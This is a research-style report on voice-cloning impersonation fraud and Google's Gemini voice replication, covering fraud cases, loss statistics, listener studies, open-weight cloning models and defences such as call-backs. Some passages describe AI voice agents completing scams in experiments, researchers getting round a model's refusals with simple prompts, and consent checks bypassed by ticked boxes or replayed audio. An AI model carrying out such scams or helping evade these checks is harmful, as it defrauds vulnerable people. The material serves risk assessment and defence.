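The disclosure rule is lighter for evidently creative or fictional works. If the novelist's book is a novel, her publisher only has to disclose the replicated voice in a way that doesn't spoil the listener's enjoyment. A line in the opening credits would probably be enough. A biography in the same voice might not qualify for the lighter rule.

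These rules can apply to developers outside Europe, since the Act covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use the system's output. An American hotel chain that answers calls from Berlin in its founder's voice could therefore have to make a disclosure to those callers, even if Google doesn't allow developers in Germany to replicate voices. Fines for breaking Article 50 go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, the upper limit would be roughly $12 billion.

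A fraudster who phones a pensioner in her grandson's voice has the same duty to disclose the deepfake, at least if he does this professionally, since the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. He won't comply. The marking duty is more useful against him because it falls on the provider, so his audio would carry a watermark without his cooperation if he used a compliant service and didn't remove the watermark.

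## What is known about voice-cloning fraud

Phoning a pensioner in her grandson's cloned voice to get money is impersonation fraud, the crime of obtaining money, information or access by pretending to be someone the victim trusts. This crime is older than voice cloning and doesn't depend on it. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a scheme that allegedly took $21 million from older Americans, with callers posing as grandchildren who had been arrested. The prosecutors described people working in call centres around Montreal, and apparently didn't allege that anyone had cloned a voice.

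Callers have reportedly used cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress, executives ordering payments and public officials, and to try to pass banks' automated voice checks. The evidence that a voice was cloned is often weak.

### Relatives and executives

Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, lost $15,000 in July 2025. A woman who sounded like her daughter called in tears and said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man claiming to be the daughter's lawyer then asked for bail in cash, and a driver collected it. When the callers demanded another $30,000, the family reached the real daughter, who was safe.

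Brightwell was certain she had heard her daughter crying, and the family suspected someone had copied the voice from videos on social media. Nobody seems to have published a recording or a technical analysis of the call. The voice may well have been a clone, but a frightened mother could also mistake a sobbing stranger for her daughter, especially over the phone.

The evidence is better in the case of Arup, a British engineering firm whose Hong Kong office lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) in January 2024. An employee received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. But the employee then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. Arup later confirmed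 that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

In the largest well-known case of this kind, according to the police, the fraudsters prepared the video in advance from public footage. The fake executives mostly gave orders rather than conversing with the employee, so the fraud didn't need a system that could hold a conversation, though it did need a good deal of preparation.

In a similar fraud in Singapore in March 2025, a finance director transferred $499,000 after a video call with a fake chief executive. The director became suspicious when the callers asked for another $1.4 million, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment. In both cases the victim saw familiar faces as well as hearing voices, so it is hard to tell how much the voices contributed to the deception.

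### Public officials

In February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked rich Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Italian police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it. Moratti said everything had seemed real, and the press widely reported that the callers had cloned Crosetto's voice. As in Brightwell's case, the public evidence for cloning is mainly that the voice convinced someone.

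Fraudsters also imitate officials' voices to get information or access. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials to break into the recipients' accounts. The following month someone imitated the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in voice messages sent to at least two people through the messaging app Signal. The campaign's targets included three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and it caused no known financial loss.

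The proof of cloning is much stronger in a case where no money was taken. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, was behind the call. He paid a magician $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs software. Both men spoke publicly about what they had done, so the proof doesn't depend on how the voice sounded.

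Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the telephone company that carried the calls $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025, though he had never denied arranging the call. The episode was closer to election interference than to fraud as defined here, but it is a useful benchmark for evidence because investigators knew who made the clone, what it cost and which company's software produced it.

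### Bank voice checks

Some banks verify customers by voice over the phone. Their software compares the caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, using speaker verification much like that in a consent check. The bank's task is harder because the audio comes through a telephone line and the caller may have a cold or be near traffic.

Journalists have used clones of their own voices to get past banks' voice checks. Joseph Cox did it at Lloyds Bank in 2023 for the news site Motherboard, and the BBC's Shari Vahl did it at Santander and Halifax in 2024. Both were accessing their own accounts, so they already had personal details that a thief would have needed to find. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a theft in which a cloned voice passed a bank's voice check.

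Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested voice authentication in 2023, using synthetic speech altered to make it harder for security software to recognise as fake. They got past the weaker systems they tested up to 99 per cent of the time within six attempts. A single four-second attempt on Amazon Connect, a commercial service for call centres, worked 10 per cent of the time, and the success rate rose above 40 per cent in under 30 seconds.

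Repeated attempts matter a great deal here. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing a bank's voice check, an attacker who tries five times has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once. A bank that blocks the voice check after two failures would limit that chance to 19 per cent, and it can still ask for a code or call the customer back before it moves any money.

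British losses don't suggest a wave of voice-cloning thefts from bank accounts. Criminals took £104.4 million through online, mobile and telephone banking without the customer's authorisation in 2025, 27 per cent less than in 2024. Telephone banking losses were the lowest on record, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. The decline may partly reflect customers moving to banking apps, which leaves fewer phone calls to attack.

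### What the official figures count

Most official statistics on impersonation combine all methods, whether or not they use AI. The exception is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which in 2025 began labelling complaints that mention AI, but its label groups cloned voices with chatbots and fake photographs.

| Body and category | Reported losses in 2025 | What the category includes |
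|---|---|---|
| FTC, imposter scams | $3.5 billion | Impersonation by any method |
| IC3, business email compromise | $3.05 billion | Fraudulent business payments, mostly arranged by email |
| IC3, government impersonation | $798 million | Any method |
| IC3, AI-related complaints | $893 million | Any reported use of AI, in any crime |
| IC3, distress scams | More than $5 million | Fake emergencies involving relatives, which the FBI associates with voice cloning |
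| UK Finance, impersonation of banks, police and other organisations | £92.4 million | Any method |
| UK Finance, chief executive scams | £5.6 million | Any method |

The rows overlap, and the bodies collect their data differently, so the amounts can't be added together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, relies on reports from the public. Announcing its 2025 figures, the FTC (2026) attributed nearly $1 billion of the losses to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies. It gave no separate figure for AI. Reports of government impersonation rose 40 per cent, but the FTC partly attributed the rise to fake text messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't involve voice.

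The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) comes closest to counting voice-cloning fraud. IC3 received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2 per cent of its total. Losses came to $893 million, including $632 million from fake investments. Some of the investment frauds used a celebrity's cloned voice in an advertisement, while others used a chatbot to write messages.

Three categories are closer to the cases above. AI-related losses were $30.3 million for business email compromise, $19.0 million for romance and other confidence scams (including the distress scams), and $7.1 million for government impersonation. Together they total $56.4 million, about 6 per cent of all AI-related losses. Even this sum includes losses from emails and dating profiles written by chatbots, so it isn't an estimate of what criminals stole with cloned voices.

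AI-related complaints accounted for about 1 per cent of losses from business email compromise and about 1 per cent of losses from government impersonation. The 135 businesses that mentioned AI lost an average of $224,000 each, compared with $123,000 for all victims of business email compromise. AI may make the fraud more profitable, or companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so be more likely to find out how the fraudster did it.

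British losses to impersonation scams have mostly been falling. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police dropped from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, while voice cloning became cheap and easy. In 2025 alone, losses to chief executive scams fell by 53 per cent and the number of cases fell by 29 per cent, to 197. Losses to all impersonation scams fell by 12 per cent that year, according to UK Finance.

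This is decent evidence that cloning has not yet overwhelmed Britain's banks, but weak evidence that it does no harm. Banks were improving their warnings and payment checks over the same years, and losses might have fallen further without cloning. UK Finance also describes its two kinds of impersonation scam as criminals posing as police, bank staff or other organisations, so a call from a fake grandson has no obvious place in either.

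British losses to scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves rose 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). That total includes fake investments and goods that never arrive, which drove the increase in 2025. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026) reports that impersonation cases among the bank's customers fell 3 per cent in the year to June 2026, while the average loss rose 10 per cent to £3,516. Cases involving fake police or bank staff rose 18 per cent year on year in the second quarter. Lloyds didn't attribute the increase to AI, and copying a particular employee's voice wouldn't help fool a victim who has never met the bank's fraud team.

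### Why the share due to cloning is poorly known

Victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned, and they usually have no recording for anyone to examine. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI was involved, citing the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses. This is surely true of some victims, but the gap doesn't prove it, because much of the $8 billion may have involved no AI.

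After years of news stories about cloned voices, victims may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a caller used a clone when the caller was just a good actor. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 families report distress calls and 100 of the calls used a clone. If half of those 100 families recognise the clone and 20 per cent of the other 900 wrongly believe they heard one, the official count would be 230. That is more than twice the true number, even though it would include only half of the real cases. If only 2 per cent of the 900 were wrong, the count would be 68, which is too low.

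Official counts depend on victims reporting the fraud, and someone who has given $15,000 to a stranger may be too embarrassed to do so. IC3 has no AI figures from before 2025, so its data can't yet show a trend. UK Finance counts only cases with a loss, which leaves out people who hung up without losing money.

Surveys produce far larger numbers. McAfee, which sells security software, reported in 2023 that one in four adults in seven countries had experienced an AI voice scam or knew somebody who had. In 2024 the British bank Starling reported that 28 per cent of UK adults believed criminals had targeted them with a cloned voice in the past year. That would be roughly 15 million people, about 600 times the number of impersonation cases involving a loss that UK Finance recorded in 2025. Some gap is natural because most attempts fail, but respondents also had no reliable way of knowing whether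 a voice was cloned. The surveys are a reason to look for better data, but they are too unreliable to use for estimating the size of the problem.

Firm proof that a voice was cloned normally requires a recording, a confession, equipment seized by police or records from the company whose software made the voice. Few families who lose $15,000 will get an investigation that thorough. A watermark could help if the software added one and somebody kept the audio.

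### Whether people can hear the difference

Mistaking a cloned voice for a familiar person's is different from failing to notice that it is synthetic. A grandmother can make the first mistake when she hears a clone of her grandson's voice. A bank clerk who has never heard the grandson can't, but can still fail to notice that the voice is synthetic. The grandmother may also notice something odd in the voice, but blame a bad line and remain sure that it's him.

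Barrington and colleagues tested the two separately. They used ElevenLabs software to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from only two short recordings of each. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be artificial.

The typical listener judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person in 83 per cent of trials. The figure was 100 per cent for two real clips of one person, and only 11 per cent for clips of two different people whom the researchers had chosen for their similar voices. The clones therefore usually fooled listeners who were quite good at telling people apart.

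In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A family that relied on listening would miss many clones and would sometimes hang up on a real grandson who needed help.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less ability to notice clones. They asked 50 British listeners to judge 40 human voices and 40 clones, each reading one sentence. The listeners called 62 per cent of the human voices human, and 58 per cent of the clones. The researchers summarised this with a standard measure of how well people can tell two things apart:

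d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of human voices that listeners called human, F is the share of clones they called human, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A listener who can't hear any difference scores 0. One who calls 84 per cent of the human voices and 16 per cent of the clones human scores about 2. The listeners' average was 0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from 0.

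Another 50 listeners heard the same clips mixed with 40 AI voices that weren't copies of anyone. They judged 72 per cent of the human voices to be human, along with 70 per cent of the clones and 39 per cent of the other AI voices. In that test, cloned voices were much more convincing than invented ones. The software dates from October 2024, and invented voices may have caught up since.

Differences in method probably explain some of the gap between the two studies. Lavan and colleagues gave the software about four minutes of each speaker, far more than in the American study. They also removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, human and synthetic, which took away some cues a listener might use. Barrington and colleagues kept their speakers' hesitations and longer answers.

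Neither experiment reproduces the grandmother's situation. The listeners were strangers to the speakers, heard clear audio and were concentrating on the task. The grandmother has heard her grandson's voice for twenty years, which might help her notice a poor copy, but she is frightened, the phone line hides detail, and she expects to hear her grandson because the caller has said that's who he is. Barrington and colleagues think people are more likely to be fooled outside the laboratory, which seems right for someone who isn't looking for a fake.

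A short training session may not help people much in telling AI voices from real ones. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a study published in March 2026, recorded listeners' brain responses before and after brief practice with both kinds of voice. Afterwards, their brains responded more clearly to the difference, but the listeners were no better at telling which voices were real. The researchers hope that longer, more targeted training could turn the brain's response into a usable skill, but this is still a hypothesis.

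Listeners might detect a cloned voice more easily in a longer conversation. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57 per cent for clips of people reading a script and 77 per cent for unscripted answers. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That is sensible, but calling the person back on their usual number doesn't depend on being able to recognise a fake voice.

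### Calls run entirely by software

In most of the cases above, the synthetic voice delivered a prepared message or a person appears to have run the call. Software can also conduct the whole conversation. In 2024, Richard Fang, Dylan Bowman and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois tested agents built on an OpenAI model that listens and speaks. The agents attempted several common scams, such as obtaining a password or getting someone to transfer money.

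The agents completed the task in 36 per cent of attempts, at an average cost of about 75 cents. Success ranged from 20 to 60 per cent depending on the scam, and the agents often failed because they misheard something or made a mistake using a website. The researchers played the victims and acted credulous, so the experiment measured whether software could complete all the steps of a scam but gave little evidence of how many people would believe it.

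João Figueiredo and colleagues in Portugal tested ViKing, an automated caller built from commercially available AI services, on 240 people recruited to answer the phone as employees of an invented company. About half gave away information they were supposed to protect. The proportion was roughly three quarters among those who had received no warning and about a third among those given the strongest warnings.

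The difference between the groups is useful because a warning is easy to give and prevented many of the disclosures. The overall success rate is harder to apply to real life. The participants had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have thought that answering the caller's questions was part of the job. But they also knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful than employees normally are.

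Neither ViKing nor the Illinois agents copied the voice of anyone the participants knew, so these studies don't measure the effect of combining a convincing conversation with a familiar voice. Nor does a 2025 study of romance scams led by Gilad Gressel, in which 22 participants exchanged text messages with a person and an AI agent over a week. When asked to install a harmless app, 46 per cent complied with the AI's request and 18 per cent with the human's. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason not to assume that people trust an AI less than a person when they don't know it's an AI.

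Outside the laboratory, the clearest example of AI holding long conversations with unsuspecting callers is Daisy, an AI character with the voice of a chatty grandmother, which the British telephone company O2 introduced in 2024 to waste fraudsters' time. O2 said that Daisy had kept some of them talking for 40 minutes. If AI can keep professional fraudsters talking for that long, it could presumably do the same with ordinary people. But there seems to be no well-documented criminal case in which software conducted an entire scam call in the cloned voice of someone the victim knew.

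### Gemini's replicated voices

As of early December 2026, no publicly reported fraud appears to have involved a voice replicated with Gemini, but the feature is too new for this to be reassuring. Google introduced it in text-to-speech on 23 September and in Gemini 4 Live on 2 December. The annual fraud figures from the FBI, the FTC and UK Finance cover 2025, and the newest British figures end in June 2026.

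Fraud can take a long time to become public. Arup's employee made the transfers in January 2024, but the public didn't learn the company's name until May. A family might report a distress call the same day and never learn which company's software produced the voice.

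## How far the feature changes the risk

There are no reported frauds using a voice replicated with Gemini, so any estimate of the change in risk has to compare what criminals could do with the feature to what they can already do without it.

### The argument that it raises the risk

The feature raises the risk only if it makes convincing live impersonation easier, dishonest people can get access to it, they prefer it to other tools, and victims lose more as a result.

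The claim about live impersonation is plausible. A recording in a grandson's cloned voice can cry for help but can't answer when his grandmother asks which police station he is in, whereas a live model can answer at once in the same voice. Separate experiments have shown that listeners mistake most clones for the real person and that automated callers can get information out of people, but apparently nobody has tested the two together.

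Criminals can already talk live in someone else's voice, using software that converts their speech as they talk. This lets an experienced fraudster run the conversation. A live model mainly replaces the fraudster's labour. Gemini 4 Live can reply in 0.39 seconds, but like a human fraudster, it may not know what the real person knows. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive got a call about a confidential deal from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

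Some dishonest people can surely get access by building up a spending record, stealing a developer's key or faking a consent recording with another cloning tool. But every voice has to pass the consent check. If a gang wanted to pose as 500 different grandsons and four in five of its fake consent recordings passed, it would need about 625 attempts, and Google would have a record of about 125 failures from one customer. A gang imitating one chief executive needs only one success, so the check is a bigger obstacle to family scams than to business fraud.

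There is some evidence that people who misuse cloned voices choose well-known commercial services. The magician who cloned President Biden's voice for the New Hampshire call used ElevenLabs, although free cloning software already existed. Gemini 4 Live is also convenient, because developers don't have to connect several programs or buy a powerful computer.

The argument seems weakest on convenience, because checks also affect how convenient a service is. To make the same clone under Google's reported conditions, the magician would have needed a Tier 3 project and a recording of Biden agreeing to it. A fraudster who wants convenience will look for a service with fewer checks.

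Losses could rise because a gang would no longer need a human caller for each conversation. If the Illinois experiment is representative, a gang using a live model can hold hundreds of conversations at once for less than a dollar each.

Yet the gang still has to collect the money. In the Brightwell case, a driver came for the $15,000 in cash. Ten drivers making four collections each can collect from 40 victims a day, however many people the calls deceive. Bank transfers require accounts that the gang can empty before a bank freezes them. More calls would still help the gang, because it could send its drivers to the victims with the most money, but losses wouldn't rise in proportion to the number of calls.

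### The argument that it adds little

The opposing argument is that anyone can already clone a voice cheaply, and that a fraudster has little reason to use a paid, identifiable account with a consent check and a watermark.

Some of the best evidence comes from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. Its March 2025 report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, reviewed cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

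The reviewers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. IT Brew (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them proceed after they ticked a box or made a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports considered easy to get around. Resemble AI required speech recorded on the spot, but the reviewers got past this by playing a recording from a computer.

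Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn, who covered the review for the technology site The Register. So at three of those companies, a fraudster with a new email address could have cloned a stranger's voice by ticking a box.

The trade news site Biometric Update reported that one of the companies defended its record by citing safeguards such as customer screening and "No-Go Voice" technology, an ElevenLabs safeguard that blocks clones of hundreds of public figures. This technology may stop someone from copying a president's voice, but it can't protect people who aren't on the list, such as someone's grandson.

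Consumer Reports recommended several safeguards, including payment details, a unique consent script, watermarks and a block on phrases common in scams, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article. Google does fairly well against these recommendations.

| Recommended safeguard | Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech | Gemini 4 Live |
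|---|---|---|
| A technical check of the speaker's consent | Yes, with a voice match | Yes, according to launch reports |
| A unique script for each speaker | Not documented | Not documented |
| Payment details | Spending requirement not documented | Yes, through the reported Tier 3 rule |
| A watermark | Yes | Very probably |
| A block on common scam phrases | Not documented | Not documented |

A block on scam phrases would be hard to get right. "I've had an accident and I need money" is a typical line from a distress scam, but it could also appear in a novelist's audiobook. A live model has access to more of the conversation, and could refuse to continue when the other person starts reading out a card number.

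The market has changed since the review. Speechify now requires a fresh spoken phrase for each voice, and Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in July 2025. The review also examined what the products required, not how often criminals used them. It supports the claim that cloning was easy elsewhere in 2025, but a fraudster in December 2026 may find fewer commercial services that require only a ticked box.

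### Voice models that anyone can download

Stricter safeguards at commercial services matter less if a fraudster can run a voice-cloning model on a personal computer. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its maker can't close a user's account or check consent each time someone clones a voice.

These models improved quickly in 2026. Pinggy's *Best Open Source Self-Hosted Text-to-Speech Models in 2026* (2026) reports that Breeze TTS 2, whose parameters became available on 25 August, scored 1,215 in blind listening tests, compared with 1,177 for ElevenLabs' flagship model, Eleven v3. Pinggy sells a service to people who host their own software, so it has an interest in recommending such models, but the scores come from Speech Arena, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

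The scores use the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. On the usual scale, the chance that a listener prefers model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's score minus B's. Breeze's 38-point lead means that listeners should prefer it to Eleven v3 about 55 per cent of the time, so the two are nearly level.

Those tests let each model use its own ready-made voices, so they are little help in comparing cloning. In a separate test, every model clones the same eight voices. The best downloadable model, Voxtral TTS from the French company Mistral, scored 1,010, and Breeze scored 1,002. The best closed model, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, scored 1,120, so by the same formula listeners should prefer its clones to Voxtral's about 65 per cent of the time. That advantage is real but too small to make a fraudster give up on downloadable models. Listeners in these tests choose the better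 clip and don't judge whether a clone would fool the speaker's relatives.

Voxtral may be less useful to a fraudster than its score suggests. Pinggy says it can clone a voice from about three seconds of audio, but duarteocarmo wrote in *TTS doesn't suck anymore* in May 2026 that Voxtral didn't support cloning, unlike the Chinese model Qwen3-TTS. Mistral may have left something out of the downloadable version that it kept for its own service. The disagreement hardly affects the broader point, because Qwen3-TTS and Breeze both clone voices.

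Voice cloning can run on ordinary hardware. Breeze needs a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, which many gaming computers have, and another cloning model, VoxCPM2, runs without a graphics card. Several of the best models have licences that forbid commercial use, and Boson AI's licence for Higgs Audio V3 also bans fraud and cloning without consent. These terms would matter to a legitimate business such as a hotel chain, but they won't deter a criminal who is prepared to steal $15,000.

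NVIDIA chose a more effective restriction for its Magpie-Multilingual model: it removed the ability to clone a voice from a sample, leaving five fixed voices. However, NVIDIA offers cloning in a separate model, and restricting one company's model doesn't stop people from using other cloning models they have already downloaded.

Text-to-speech alone can't hold a conversation, so a fraudster would have to combine it with speech recognition and a language model. As a rough illustration, suppose recognition takes 0.3 seconds, the first words of a reply take 0.5 seconds and the voice takes 0.1 seconds. The total delay of 0.9 seconds would be longer than Gemini 4 Live's but slightly shorter than that of Google's previous live model. A caller pretending to be in a police station could also blame the delay on a bad connection.

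Other companies also offer fully live models with cloned voices. In January 2026, NVIDIA published PersonaPlex, a downloadable conversational model that can take its voice from a speech sample. ElevenLabs has sold software for building live voice agents since 2024. OpenAI offers approved customers voices made from recordings in GPT-Live, though so far only with English accents.

Fraudsters don't always choose sensibly. Some will use a traceable service because they already know it, or because they live somewhere the American police can't easily reach. A watermark won't deter someone who expects nobody to record the call. These are good reasons to expect some misuse of Gemini, but they don't show that the same people would have given up without it.

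### Putting numbers on the disagreement

The two arguments disagree about the terms in a simple formula:

added harm = N × Δs × L

N is the number of fraud attempts that move to the tool or begin because of it, Δs is how much the tool raises each attempt's chance of success, and L is the average loss when an attempt succeeds. If 1,000 attempts a year used Gemini, the tool raised each one's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and the average loss was $10,000, the added harm would be 1,000 × 0.01 × $10,000, or $100,000 a year.

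All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | Attempts (N) | Extra success (Δs) | Average loss (L) | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 1 point | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Almost nobody chooses Gemini | 50 | 1 point | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Gangs automate their calls with it | 100,000 | 1 point | $10,000 | $10 million |
| The voice is much more persuasive | 1,000 | 5 points | $10,000 | $500,000 |
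| The targets are companies | 1,000 | 1 point | $200,000 | $2 million |

Doubling any of the three terms doubles the result, so the term that could vary most matters most. Average losses in the British and American figures differ by a factor of roughly 50, depending on the kind of victim. The extra chance of success is probably no more than a few percentage points if most attempts fail anyway. The number of attempts could be close to zero, or in the hundreds of thousands if software makes the calls. Which tools fraudsters choose therefore matters more than the exact quality of the voice.

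An attempt that wouldn't have happened without Gemini also adds more harm than one that would otherwise have used another tool. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attempts would have happened anyway, and Gemini raises their chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent. That adds nine thefts. The other 100 attempts are new, so all three of the thefts they produce at a 3 per cent success rate are extra. The new attempts are a tenth of the total but account for a quarter of the added thefts.

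The terms also limit one another. To make 100,000 distress calls in relatives' voices, a gang would need nearly 100,000 different clones, each with a consent recording. If the text-to-speech limit of 200 stored voices applies to the live model, it would be another obstacle, though temporary keys would get around it. The gang could use one clone of a politician for all 100,000 calls, but few people would believe the politician was personally calling them to ask for money. The $10 million case is therefore unlikely for fraud that depends on a familiar voice. It is more plausible for calls from a fake bank employee, which don't need a replicated voice.

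The feature can even make scammers less successful. If a gang switches from a downloadable model to Gemini and Google closes the gang's account after three calls, some families keep money they would otherwise have lost.

### Misuse that passes every check

A fraudster could consent to the replication of their own voice and then share calls with the software. The software could ring hundreds of people in that voice, posing as a bank's fraud department, and the fraudster could take over when a victim hesitates or asks something awkward. A preset voice could pose as the bank just as well, but the victim would hear a different voice when the fraudster took over. Because the consent would be genuine and the recordings would match, only the content of the calls could reveal the fraud.

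An accomplice could also imitate someone else's voice and consent to having the imitation copied, like the voice actor who imitates a broadcaster. This could work against one company whose chief executive has a distinctive voice, but it would be hard to imitate a different person for each of hundreds of families.

Someone who steals a developer account avoids the consent check if the account already contains a useful voice. Careless handling of keys is common. The security company GitGuardian found 23.8 million newly exposed passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2024, though very few of them would open a project with a replicated voice. A thief who found the hotel founder's voice could try to deceive the hotel's staff and suppliers, who know the founder and might act on an instruction to pay an invoice. The same voice would be no use for posing as a stranger's grandson.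 Such thefts would probably cause few but expensive frauds.

The most common problem may be guests mistaking the hotel's assistant for the founder, with no crime involved. Google faced a similar problem in 2018, when it demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that booked a haircut by phone and said "um" like a person. The receptionist apparently didn't know it was software. After criticism, Google said it would build in disclosure.

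Guests who trust a wrong answer because they think the founder gave it may have some legal protection if they lose money as a result. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a hotel would be unwise to count on a better result than Air Canada got.

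This misunderstanding could affect impersonation fraud indirectly, though it isn't fraud itself and the formula doesn't count it as a theft. If companies often call people in familiar voices that turn out to be software, people may become more suspicious of such calls, which would help them, or they may get so used to slightly odd voices that they stop noticing them. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

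### What Google's model cards report

A model card describes a model and the tests its developer has run on it. Google's cards could help with two of the unknowns: how often the model will take part in an obvious scam when asked, and how often a false consent recording gets through.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) describes automated and human evaluations during development, further human evaluations by specialist teams, and ethics and safety reviews before release. It refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, for safety policies, risks and mitigations. It doesn't mention a test for impersonation, which is less surprising than it would be for a cloning product, because these products translate and transcribe speech and don't offer voice replication.

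The card does report on what Google calls frontier safety, and Google concluded that none of the three audio models was likely to reach its "critical capability levels", which are thresholds for severe harms such as major cyberattacks. A model could be far below all of these thresholds and still imitate a relative's voice convincingly.

According to the card, the translation model's voice can shift after a long pause, or stay on one person's voice when several people speak in quick succession. If replicated voices in Gemini 4 Live drifted in the same way, a suspicious listener might notice an impersonation during a long call. This is speculation, since replication may use a more stable method.

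The earlier card for the conversational model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations (Google DeepMind, 2026). TrustList's summary of the Gemini 4 Audio card contains no safety results, but a short product listing could easily omit them. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, also lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Audio dated 24 September 2026, the day after replication arrived in text-to-speech. The 3.8 and 4 cards are the natural places to look for any results on replicated voices.

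Google could design a useful test without much difficulty. It could submit 1,000 synthetic consent recordings and publish how many passed. It could also measure how often the live model refused to run common scams, including when testers disguised the request. Disguised requests matter because the Illinois researchers used simple prompts to get around refusals by OpenAI's model. Readers would learn more about the risk from these results than from another general description of safety reviews.

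### Defences that work against any voice tool

Google's checks can prevent only frauds that would have used Google's model. A defence on the victim's side can also stop calls made with downloadable cloning software or a voice changer, or by a good actor.

Suppose criminals make 100,000 voice-fraud attempts a year with other tools, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total loss of $20 million. Gemini adds $120,000 to that in the invented example with 900 transferred attempts and 100 new ones. A habit that prevented one in ten of the other thefts would save $2 million, compared with $120,000 from blocking every fraudulent use of Gemini.

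Calling back on a known number is the most promising defense. A grandmother who gets a call in her grandson's voice can hang up and ring the number she has always used for him. A fraudster can make that number appear on her screen when he calls, but this doesn't redirect the call she makes.

The method fails if the grandson doesn't answer, as may well happen if he is at work. The caller may also prepare for it by saying that the police have taken his phone. The grandmother can then try his parents or ask for a family code word, which the FBI has recommended, but people forget code words under stress, and some will reveal one if the caller sounds upset enough. In a company, it is more reliable to have a written rule that nobody makes an unusual payment until they have called the person who requested it, using the company directory, and a second employee has approved it. Employees can follow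 this rule without accusing the chief executive of being a fake.

Phones can also warn people during a call. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones analyses the conversation on the device and alerts the user to patterns such as an urgent demand to move money. It responds to what the caller says, so it doesn't matter which tool made the voice. As Google described it in 2025, users have to turn the feature on, and it doesn't run on calls from their contacts. A fraudster who fakes the grandson's number could therefore avoid it when a cloned voice is most useful. The exception for contacts makes sense because few people want software analysing every conversation with their family.

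Banks can remove one target by no longer accepting a voice as a password. OpenAI recommended in 2024 that banks phase out voice authentication for access to accounts. A bank could still use a voice match as one sign of identity among several, alongside the customer's phone and recent behaviour, as long as a match alone never opens the account. Some blind or disabled customers may find speaking easier than typing a code, so banks would need to offer them another convenient method.

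The law on automated calls helps less with fraud than it might seem to. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so companies generally need a person's consent before calling them with one. Anyone called without consent can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. A hotel that called 10,000 guests in its founder's voice without their consent could owe $5 million. The rule doesn't apply when guests call the hotel.

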